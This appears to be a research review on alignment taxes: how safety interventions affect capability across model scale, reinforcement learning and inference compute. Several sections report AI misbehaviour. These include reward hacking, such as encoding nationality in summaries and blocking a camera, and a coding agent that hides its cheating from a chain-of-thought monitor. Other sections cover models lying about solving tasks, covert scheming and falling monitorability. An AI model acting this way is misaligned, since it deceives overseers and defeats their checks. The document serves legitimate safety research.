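Two papers from Anthropic give direct evidence that the effect of alignment interventions on capability can change sign with scale. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Its simplest intervention was a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. Another intervention, called context distillation, trained models to behave as if the prompt were present.

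On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made small models significantly worse, apparently by confusing them, but it noticeably improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the prompt and the distilled version both caused a small loss with no clear trend in model size. The cost of one intervention thus changed sign on one kind of task and stayed roughly constant on another. (Lambada is itself a delicate test: formatting choices changed the score much more than the prompt did.)

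In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a much stronger intervention. They trained models with RL to give answers that people would judge helpful and harmless, then averaged accuracy over seven standard tests. Small models lost capability, which the team calls a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than versions without this training when the prompt contained only the question, and equally well when it also included worked examples. The team warns that naively extrapolating from alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

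*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* puts the change from capability loss to capability gain in this study at about 10 billion parameters. A developer who tested models only up to 3 billion parameters would have forecast a loss and might have rejected a method that improved the larger models.

This pattern may not hold in general. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones, and Bai and colleagues say it made some improvements look misleadingly sudden. Since the gain disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, the training may mostly have taught large models to recognize what kind of answer was expected.

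Bai and colleagues also compared their models on these tests with plain language models rather than helpful-only versions, so the result does not isolate the effect of harmlessness training. They did find a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it was weaker in large models. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training the reward models, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters and by 1.5% at 52 billion.

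The result also may not apply to interventions against scheming. Training on human preferences teaches a model to follow instructions, which helps on most tests, but filtering out text about AI has no such obvious benefit. A change from reducing capability to improving it seems plausible for filtering only if the removed text was harming the model in some other way.

The safety benefit can be just as hard to see in small models. When Askell and colleagues tested models with prompts that invited toxic replies, the larger reduction in toxicity appeared only at about 12 billion parameters. Comparing small models with and without the intervention would have made it look both harmful to capability and ineffective.

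Small-scale estimates can also err in the other direction, by understating the effort needed to reach a safety target, which affects the capability cost. The pilot in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* used Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the training compute needed to correct stated risky dispositions grew only as model size to the power 0.48. But the local exponent rose towards 1 at the larger sizes, so a fit to the small models alone would have underestimated the compute needed for larger ones. The paper proves that this happens whenever the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, because the fastest-growing term eventually makes up most of the total. For example, suppose the effort is 100*N*^0.2 + *N*, with *N* in billions of parameters. At one billion parameters, the second term is 1% of the total. Extrapolating the local trend from there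 to a trillion parameters gives an effort of about 425, but the true value is about 1,400.

### What a correlation between benchmarks can show

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) claims to have found a general transition from alignment tax to alignment bonus as models grow. The preprint covers 63 base models from 16 families and uses two public benchmarks. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, while TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Amin divides the change in TruthfulQA score between neighbouring model sizes by the change in HellaSwag score. A negative ratio means truthfulness fell as reasoning improved, which Amin calls the tax phase. The estimated size at which the ratio turns positive ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. For Pythia, a family of open research models, it is 3.5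 billion, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

The preprint's main comparison is between small and large base models, with no alignment intervention, so it does not measure an alignment tax in the sense that matters here. Two benchmark scores can move in opposite directions as models grow even if no method for improving one would harm the other.

The headline correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across eight Pythia models is weak evidence for the same reason. Any quantity that rises steadily with model size will have a correlation close to −1 with any quantity that falls steadily, and Askell and colleagues note that TruthfulQA was designed so that larger models would do worse. The eight models also go up to 12 billion parameters, well past the supposed transition at 3.5 billion, and a correlation this close to −1 is hard to reconcile with a reversal among the largest models.

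Several of the supporting results have similar problems:

- Amin divides both scores by the width of the model, and the correlation becomes strongly positive. Two constant scores of 30 and 40, divided by widths of 1, 2 and 4, become 30, 15, 7.5 and 40, 20, 10, which correlate perfectly. Amin acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a false correlation.
- The preprint presents a model from the OLMo family as independent confirmation because it lies exactly on the predicted boundary. Amin had used that model's own scores to set the boundary.
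- Better training data supposedly removed the tax between two generations of Qwen models. Other parts of the recipe changed too, and Amin concedes that this is not a controlled comparison.
- The abstract claims that adding a "truth direction" to a small model's activations corrects 60% of misaligned outputs. The experiment measured how often the outputs changed. In one example, a question about whether penguins can fly produced the reply that the Antarctic is a paradise for penguins.

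The survey of model families is still useful because it shows that TruthfulQA trends change direction at different sizes in different families, so a developer shouldn't assume that 10 billion parameters is a safe minimum for its own models. But it gives no estimate of how alignment training would affect any of them.

### How often benchmark scores follow a predictable curve

Emergence, inverse scaling and other departures from smooth improvement are not rare. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of many sizes on several text collections. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse (inverse scaling), rose in a sudden S-shaped jump (emergence), changed direction, was noisy, or showed no trend.

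The finding that 61% of tasks were unpredictable comes from one experimental setup and may not hold for abilities in general. When the team compared its results on ten of the tasks with those from *DataDecide*, some of the patterns differed. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in *DataDecide*, but a trend was visible in the earlier study, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Developers should therefore check each benchmark on their own ladder of models before extrapolating a capability cost from it.

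The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the better-looking of two training corpora changed depending on whether the team measured loss on web text or computer code. This is a serious problem for filters and added documents, which change the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities across sizes, settings and architectures, provided the training data stays the same. An estimate based on loss is therefore more reliable for a change in architecture than for a filter, where the developer also has to compare abilities directly.

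### Detecting a cost earlier

Continuous metrics such as bits per byte are the easiest remedy to apply, but they won't help if the model hasn't begun to learn the ability. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, runs still fell into two separate clusters when measured with continuous metrics.

Another approach is to fine-tune small models on the task, which means training them a little further on examples of it. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and others (2024) in which this made some abilities appear at smaller sizes, probably because the small models could learn the task but had seen too few examples. A developer could fine-tune the treated and untreated small models on the same examples and compare the results. However, fine-tuning may repair the damage it is supposed to reveal. If a filter removed most discussion of AI experiments, a few thousand examples of such experiments might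 restore the ability in the small treated model, but the frontier model would not be trained on those examples. To check for this, the developer should vary the number of examples and see whether the gap between the two small models closes as that number grows.

Observational scaling laws, which Ruan used to predict complex abilities from simpler tests on public models, could in principle give an estimate before small models can do the complex task at all. The developer would run the simple tests on models with and without the intervention, then calculate the predicted difference in the complex ability. This assumes that simple and complex abilities are related in the same way in treated models, though almost all of the models used to fit that relation would be untreated. Amin notes that a single dimension explains about 80% of the variation in this kind of benchmark data. The damage from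 an intervention could fall in the remaining 20%, for example if it removed knowledge of one subject but left general ability intact.

The last remedy is to set a minimum scale and report no estimates below it. For loss, the minimum can be small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found a usable scaling law starting from models with 4 million parameters, but only when they tried about 256 combinations of hyperparameters at each size. With four combinations, they saw no such law. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The team concludes that extrapolating the loss from such small models still compounds small errors. In a paired experiment, the developer would have to repeat the search in both arms, which takes about 512 runs at each size. At 4 million parameters, each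 run takes less than an hour on one GPU.

For an ability, the minimum model size depends on the test. The baseline score has to be far enough above chance that the smallest penalty the developer cares about would produce a measurable gap. In the invented task, a 20% penalty lowers the score by 1.3 points at 100 units of compute, so a developer that can measure gaps of one point should use only models of that size or larger. As happened with token filtering, all but the largest model in a ladder may be too weak for standard benchmarks.

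Clearing this minimum doesn't guarantee the right sign, since Bai and colleagues' small models scored high enough on many tests to show a loss. For post-training methods, the developer can check the sign on an existing model with more than 10 billion parameters. For pretraining filters, it has to pay to train a large pair of models. If it can't afford to, it should report the effect on that ability as unknown and leave it out of any average, because counting it as zero would make the intervention look less harmful than the evidence supports.

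## Penalties in reinforcement learning

Three of the safety team's four proposals take effect only in RL: shorter episodes, approved steps, and no reward pressure on the chain of thought. Both arms of the experiment can start from the same pretrained model, so their pretraining losses are identical however much the finished models differ. A developer that looked only at pretraining loss would estimate that none of the three proposals reduces capability.

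Pretraining loss is still useful for judging changes to the pretraining data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the compute for pretraining and for RL in one controlled domain, and found that pretraining loss strongly predicted how often a model solved a problem on its first attempt after RL. A data filter that raises the loss will therefore probably leave the model weaker after RL too. Comparing pretrained models can't show which of two reward rules weakens a given model more, so for that the developer needs to plot success rate against RL compute under each rule.

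### The ceiling and the speed of learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate (the share of correct attempts) on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They described the pass rate R after RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

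R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. An intervention can lower A, the highest pass rate the model can reach with that recipe, or it can change C_mid and B, which determine how quickly the pass rate approaches A.

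Most of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tried mainly affected speed, but a few changed the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But removing this fix from their final recipe, which combined the best choices, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The capability lost to an alignment intervention may also depend on the rest of the recipe, so the developer should measure it with the recipe it intends to use.

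The curves predicted later training well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run gave a ceiling of 64.5% and closely matched the results up to 100,000. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve everything, but the model levelled off near 65%. For a much larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings that differed only slightly, and the team treats two percentage points as the margin of error.

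These forecasts extrapolate by a factor of two or three within a single run, far less than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The ceiling also depends on the model. With the same recipe, it was 71% for the larger model and 61% for the smaller one. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that span model sizes to future work. To forecast an RL penalty this way, a developer would have to complete a third to a half of the full run in each arm.

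### Slower learning versus a lower ceiling

Suppose a baseline starts at a pass rate of 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours and B = 2. One intervention doubles the midpoint to 5,000 GPU-hours. Another does not change the midpoint but lowers the ceiling to 55%.

| GPU-hours | Baseline | Slower learning | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 40.0% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| 5,000 | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
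| 10,000 | 57.6% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| 20,000 | 59.4% | 57.6% | 54.5% |
| 100,000 | 60.0% | 59.9% | 55.0% |

The intervention that slows learning has a compute penalty of 50% at every point, so doubling the RL compute always makes up for it. The penalty for the intervention that lowers the ceiling grows from 12% at 2,500 GPU-hours to 46% at 10,000 and 93% at 100,000. After about 6,600 GPU-hours, the baseline passes 55%, and the treated model can no longer match it with any amount of extra RL. A larger model might have a higher ceiling, but the baseline could use the larger model too.

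A developer that stopped both experiments at 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the intervention with the lower ceiling, which is the worse choice for any run longer than about 11,200. Fitting curves to such short runs may not help. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately

(A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B

and many combinations of ceiling and midpoint give the same result. In this example, cutting the ceiling from 60% to 55% looks the same early on as making learning 7% slower. The runs have to go well past the midpoint before the fit can separate the two.

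Compute is a poor unit for capability loss near the ceiling, as on a nearly solved benchmark. If the intervention lowered the ceiling by only one point, which is within Khatri and colleagues' margin of error, the compute penalty at 20,000 GPU-hours would be 39%. It is clearer to report the change in speed as a compute penalty and the change in the ceiling in percentage points.

Khatri and colleagues' results include a real case of early rankings reversing. Raising the limit on the model's output from 14,000 tokens per problem to about 32,000 moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, but raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%. By the fitted curves, the model with the shorter limit had made about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while the model with the longer limit had made about 12%. A developer testing a length limit as a safety measure could conclude from short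 runs that it improved the model. A test of shorter episodes could mislead for the same reason, although limiting an episode with many actions differs from limiting the length of one answer.

### The starting model and the size of the experiment

RL strengthens behaviour that a model already produces some of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) links RL's success to whether the base model gives the desired behaviour enough probability. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that rewards only outcomes may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model.

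This gives a pretraining filter a second way to reduce capability. Suppose the developer uses a method that compares 16 attempts at each problem, as Khatri and colleagues did. If all 16 fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the filter halves the base model's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 5%, the share of problems with at least one correct answer falls from 81% to 56%, which removes about a third of the useful problems. Halving a 1% chance lowers the share from 15% to 8%, which removes nearly half of them.

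Small models start with lower chances of success, so paired runs on them may exaggerate such penalties. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites earlier experiments on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in which the larger ones needed fewer samples to learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) argues that the design of the reward should matter more as models get smaller. If that is right, a new reward rule could seriously damage a model with 1 billion parameters but do little harm to a frontier model. For strategies that small models never find, the small runs would instead underestimate the penalty.

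There is some evidence from games that RL results can scale predictably over larger ranges of compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted rules for the best batch size and learning rate to small runs and tested those rules with ten times the compute. In Craftax, the predicted settings scored 63.5, compared with 64.8 for the best settings found by search. They also used their scaling laws to plan a Craftax run with 100 times the compute, which set a record of 54.0% on that benchmark.

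The average score did not extrapolate well, because the size of a game's rewards doesn't track learning smoothly. Zheng and colleagues instead used a version of Elo, the rating system from chess. Each pair of agents played the same set of levels, the higher score on a level counted as a win, and the team calculated ratings from the win rates. The best rating rose steadily, by about 241 points in Starpilot for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a treated agent rated 20 points below its baseline would have a compute penalty of about 17%. A developer could rate language models similarly by comparing their results problem by problem, though it is an open question whether those ratings would scale as smoothly.

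Even in games, scaling is not always regular. The best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute, and the smallest budget was so far off the trend that the team left it out of the fits. The team argues that scaling laws won't exist for arbitrary RL environments, so a developer would have to check the method on its own tasks.

The mix of tasks also matters. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, both pass rates followed clean curves of different shapes, with B at 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. A penalty measured only on mathematics would be a poor guide to the penalty on programming, and a worse one for open-ended work that no program can check.

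### Rewards won by cheating

All of these curves measure capability only if the score reflects real success. In RL, a model can raise its reward by exploiting flaws in how the developer calculates it, which researchers call reward hacking. An intervention that prevents hacking removes those rewards, so it can lower the score without making the model less capable.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the step-by-step approval method mentioned earlier, shows how this happens. Ordinary RL credits each action with all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out plans that the overseer understands, but training gives it no reason to set up a trick that earns reward several steps later.

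Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, including the programming task described earlier. In another task, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them using only the summaries. The team generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never applied the penalty. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without that information.

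The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it saw a block go in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and scored twice, while the MONA agent scored once and stopped.

The MONA agent in the grid therefore gave up about half of the available reward. In the loan task, it gave up the difference between near-perfect decisions and what a model could achieve without using nationality. In both cases the lost reward came from cheating, so none of it counts as a capability cost. On the programming task, the capability cost was negative because MONA's code did better on independent tests.

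MONA can also reduce capability, by an amount that depends on how well the overseer judges future usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if that judgement is perfect, and that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well the expert would do from each point. When they added noise to the approval in the grid task, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do well, which also made cheating more likely. They give AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a mistake to expert Go players, as an example of what MONA might miss. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about the capability lost when an agent takes hundreds.

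Cheating can reverse the sign of a measured cost. Suppose that the baseline solves 50% of problems honestly and gets credit for another 10% by cheating, while the treated model solves 53% honestly and cheats on 1%. The measured pass rates are 60% and 54%, so an intervention that improved the model by three points appears to have cost six. The remedy is to score both models with tests that neither was trained on. (Cheating also distorts agent benchmarks.)

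Reward hacking that begins late in training can also spoil a forecast, because a curve fitted to earlier results can't predict the jump. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for predicting, before RL starts, when detectable reward hacking will appear. Its predictions, learned from reference runs, captured shifts in timing when the team changed the model size, learning rate, number of attempts or order of problems. The method compares the risk of different recipes and doesn't fully simulate training, but a developer could use it to anticipate when the baseline's curve will become unreliable.

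### Anti-scheming training

OpenAI reduced covert actions in o3 and the smaller o4-mini with deliberative alignment, which taught both models to read a set of principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. The fall in covert actions is a safety result, so to estimate the capability cost, a developer would compare the treated model with one given the same amount of further training on other material.

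That comparison needs careful scoring because covert actions can earn credit. A model that hides a failed step may pass a careless grader. After anti-scheming training, it may admit the failure and score lower for the same work. The developer should therefore check the work itself and include tasks on which deception would have raised the score.

The treated models may also have fallen short of a given safety target. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the reduction as significant but incomplete. If part of the improvement appears only when a model suspects it is being tested, reaching the same target in ordinary use would take stronger training, which might reduce capability more.

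The order of training could increase the capability loss. *Why "training against scheming" is hard* (2025) argues that later training on outcomes can overwhelm earlier training against scheming, because it keeps rewarding success by any means. It cites o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes lied about having solved a task, and suggests that pressure to solve tasks had outweighed pressure to be honest. The essay recommends mixing anti-scheming training into every stage that rewards success this way, though it concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this well. Measuring the capability loss from one short treatment at the end of training would then underestimate the total. The essay also expects that early anti-scheming training would reduce reward hacking when the model later learns to code, which could lower its measured reward without making it a worse programmer.

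Order also affects other safety properties. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that a further stage of RL on instruction-following made models' reasoning easier to monitor, even when it followed long training on other tasks.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

The largest reported losses come from teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, making five passes through each. One set paired each refusal with a short, fixed piece of reasoning, while the other, from the SafeChain dataset, had long reasoning. The team measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

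| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

How much capability is lost depends heavily on the safety target. If at most 1% of answers may be harmful, only training on short refusals qualifies, and it lowers accuracy by 31 points. If the limit is 31%, SafeChain qualifies and lowers accuracy by 7 points. At a limit of 20%, the developer would do better to skip the reasoning training, since the original model was safe enough and more accurate than the one trained on short refusals.

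Results also varied with the starting model. On the science test, SafeChain lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek reasoning model by just 1 point, but the model's harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little accuracy because a closely related model had written SafeChain's reasoning.

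These numbers are poor estimates of how much capability a frontier developer would lose to safety training. Huang and colleagues trained the models to imitate example answers, with no RL. They did all the safety training after the reasoning training, with no reasoning problems mixed in to preserve the skill. Five passes through examples with short, fixed reasoning may have taught the model to stop thinking early. A control model trained on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much of the loss came from the format. Training one would have taken little compute, since each treatment took at most 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

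Other researchers dispute the size of the tax or have found ways to reduce it. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks they used, but they used only a subset of the data, consisting of harmful questions. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the mismatch between safety data and how the model itself writes. It also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that such remedies reduce the loss but a slight one remains.

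*SAVeR²* (2026) replaces most of the imitation with RL. After a warm-up on examples of reasoning about safety, the model trains on moderately difficult cases with several rewards that a program can check. This design is meant to improve safety without reducing general capability. The paper defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, and counts any rise as zero. Under this definition, noise alone can produce a tax. If safety training has no real effect and measured changes vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax will be about 0.8 points, because only the chance losses count. A developer averaging over many tests can avoid this bias by including the gains.

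## Costs paid as extra inference compute

The accuracy figures for safety-trained reasoning models are for a fixed amount of inference compute per question. A model that has lost accuracy can often regain some of it with more inference compute. The model can write a longer chain of thought, or the developer can sample *n* answers and keep the best one (best-of-*n*). A developer can therefore measure a capability loss by the extra inference compute that would undo it.

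### Leike's measure

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines this tax as the percentage of extra inference compute an aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's performance. A model that always needs best-of-2 has a tax of 100% because it writes two answers instead of one. For a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%.

The 40% figure is right only if the system discards its first answer on those tasks and draws four new ones. If the first answer counts as one of the four, the system draws three extra samples on a tenth of tasks, and the tax is 30%. The best-of-2 example counts the first answer, so 30% would be consistent with it.

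The rule for when to sample again can matter more than this. Suppose a treated model solves 50% of problems where the baseline solved 60%, and a checker always recognises a correct answer. If attempts are independent, a second answer on a randomly chosen problem adds a solution a quarter of the time, so closing the gap requires second answers on 40% of problems. If the system retries only where the first answer failed, half of the retries succeed, so it needs them on 20% of problems. Recovering the same ten points therefore takes either 40% or 20% more inference compute, before counting what the checker uses.

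Alignment interventions can also reduce the inference compute needed for a given quality of output. In human evaluations, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3 needs about 135 times as much compute per token. Leike notes that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may add to the alignment tax.

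To estimate the extra inference compute before a frontier run, the developer can run each pair of small models at several reasoning lengths and plot score against inference compute. The horizontal distance between the two curves is the extra compute. Like the training penalty, it may change with model size, so the developer has to repeat the measurement at each model size in the ladder.

### OpenAI's monitorability tax

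OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures a case in which safety requires extra inference compute. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor, typically another model, can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a task. Reading the chain of thought usually makes this much easier than looking only at actions and answers.

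OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, then gave each one RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at equal capability, measured as the average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and CodeForces (competitive programming). Because the models' measured pass rates rarely matched, OpenAI interpolated between effort levels.

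OpenAI found that a smaller model thinking for longer could match a larger model run at low reasoning effort, and that the smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The smaller model uses less compute per token but needs many more tokens. For instance, a model one-tenth the size that writes 30 times as many tokens uses three times the compute. OpenAI marks the actual multipliers for a few examples on a chart but gives no general figure.

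OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra inference compute and a small loss of capability, which are two measures of the same loss. Suppose the large model scores 60% with one unit of compute per question and 66% with three, while the small model needs three units to score 60%. The tax is then 200% more inference compute for the same score, or six percentage points when both models use three units. Adding the two would count the loss twice. Under a fixed compute budget, the capability cost is the six points.

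The result is reasonable evidence that the tradeoff exists, but a weak basis for forecasting its size. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff could differ on unfamiliar tasks.

The small model also takes less compute to train, so a developer that chooses it before pretraining can use the compute saved for the longer reasoning. There is no such saving if the developer has already trained the large model for other customers.

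Developers can reduce the extra compute by using it only on suspicious cases. In preliminary results, OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, with its earlier reasoning still in context, made the model easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. If a developer did this on 2% of tasks and each follow-up used half as much compute as the original answer, total inference compute would rise by 1%.

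### The earlier meaning of the phrase

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up by keeping strong reward pressure off the chain of thought, which is the fourth of the safety team's proposals. They expect developers who do this to deploy slightly weaker models or accept more expensive inference.

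The models are weaker because they are trained without a method that works, at least by the usual measures. The team trained a coding agent with RL and penalised it whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning as a plan to cheat. This agent solved more problems honestly throughout training than one trained without the penalty. But it also kept cheating at a significant rate, and the monitor eventually caught almost none of it. The team concluded that forgoing the penalty may be worth the lost performance.

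The extra inference compute comes from longer reasoning. Tokens are expensive, so a developer is tempted to reward brevity, but a shorter chain of thought gives the monitor less to read. If a length penalty could have removed 20% of the tokens without lowering accuracy, a developer that declines to use it generates 25% more tokens than it would with the penalty. Baker and colleagues had not yet found shorter reasoning to be a problem in practice.

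Using extra compute for monitoring can substantially improve detection. During a frontier training run, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of instances of two widespread cheats, while one given access only to actions and outputs caught 60%.

### Monitorability of the 2026 models

Since then, OpenAI's statements about the readability of its models' reasoning have become less reassuring. In March 2026, the company still described that reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The next month, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) committed OpenAI to publishing monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models. The paper also corrected the metric, because an apparent decline late in one RL run was sampling noise.

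The decline reported in September was more serious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better on alignment evaluations overall. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the next version declined further on some tests.

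In the 2025 experiments, a developer could get more readable reasoning by using more inference compute to make the reasoning longer. If monitorability is lower at most reasoning lengths, a developer that sets a minimum level of monitorability needs more extra compute to reach it, and perhaps no length is enough.

The decline may also continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretrained models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. RL and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. The study describes measures of both abilities as imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

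Changes in architecture also make inference compute harder to compare across models. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought. A developer comparing such a model with an older one should count FLOP, because token counts would understate the newer model's compute.

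Readable reasoning may not always require extra inference compute. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a form of post-training that substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example through compression. If the method worked on frontier models, the developer would need most of the extra compute only once, for training.

### Comparing training and inference costs

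The extra compute that an intervention uses at inference grows with every query, whereas the extra compute it uses in training is a fixed number of FLOP once the run is over. To compare the two, the developer has to forecast lifetime inference, which is all the compute the model will use between release and retirement.

If training uses compute C and lifetime inference uses compute I, a 20% training penalty wastes 0.2C and a 10% inference overhead uses an extra 0.1I. The inference overhead is larger once I exceeds 2C.

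That threshold compares wasted compute, but the two models are not equally good. The extra inference compute restores performance, whereas the training penalty leaves the developer with a weaker model. Making up for a 20% penalty takes 25% more training compute. If the developer uses this in the usual proportions, on a model about 12% larger and about 12% more data, each token at inference also takes about 12% more compute. The table shows the extra compute in each case when the training run uses 100 units.

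| Lifetime inference | 10% inference surcharge | 20% training penalty, not made up | 20% training penalty, made up with a larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 31 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 143 |

If the developer insists on full performance, accepting the 10% inference overhead takes less total compute than making the model larger, however much the model is used. Training the same model on more data would avoid the larger model's extra compute per token, but it would take at least 25 units of extra training compute. The 10% overhead would exceed that amount only at some point above 250 units of lifetime inference.

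A popular model can reach these levels quickly. Inference takes about a third as much compute per token as training, so inference compute reaches twice the pretraining compute once the model has processed six times as many tokens as it trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 60 trillion tokens, or two months of service at a trillion tokens a day. A large RL run would add to the training compute, so reaching the same ratio would take longer.

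Training and inference costs also fall on different people at different times. The developer pays for training before the model earns any revenue, and loses the money if the model fails. Inference costs arise only as customers use the model. Customers who pay by the token pay for longer reasoning themselves, while the developer pays for it under a flat subscription. The developer can also limit the extra inference compute to difficult or risky tasks, or stop using it later, but a training penalty affects every task for as long as the model is in use.

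A large alignment tax can add little to total spending if the system is used sparingly. Leike considers AI systems that do the alignment research needed for each new generation of models. If that work would take compute worth 1% of the new system's development cost, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11% of that cost. The same tax on a consumer product would multiply its inference bill by 11. He warns that a tax this high is workable for research only if the next generation's tax is not much higher than the current one's, since the taxes would otherwise compound.

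### Where the measure breaks down

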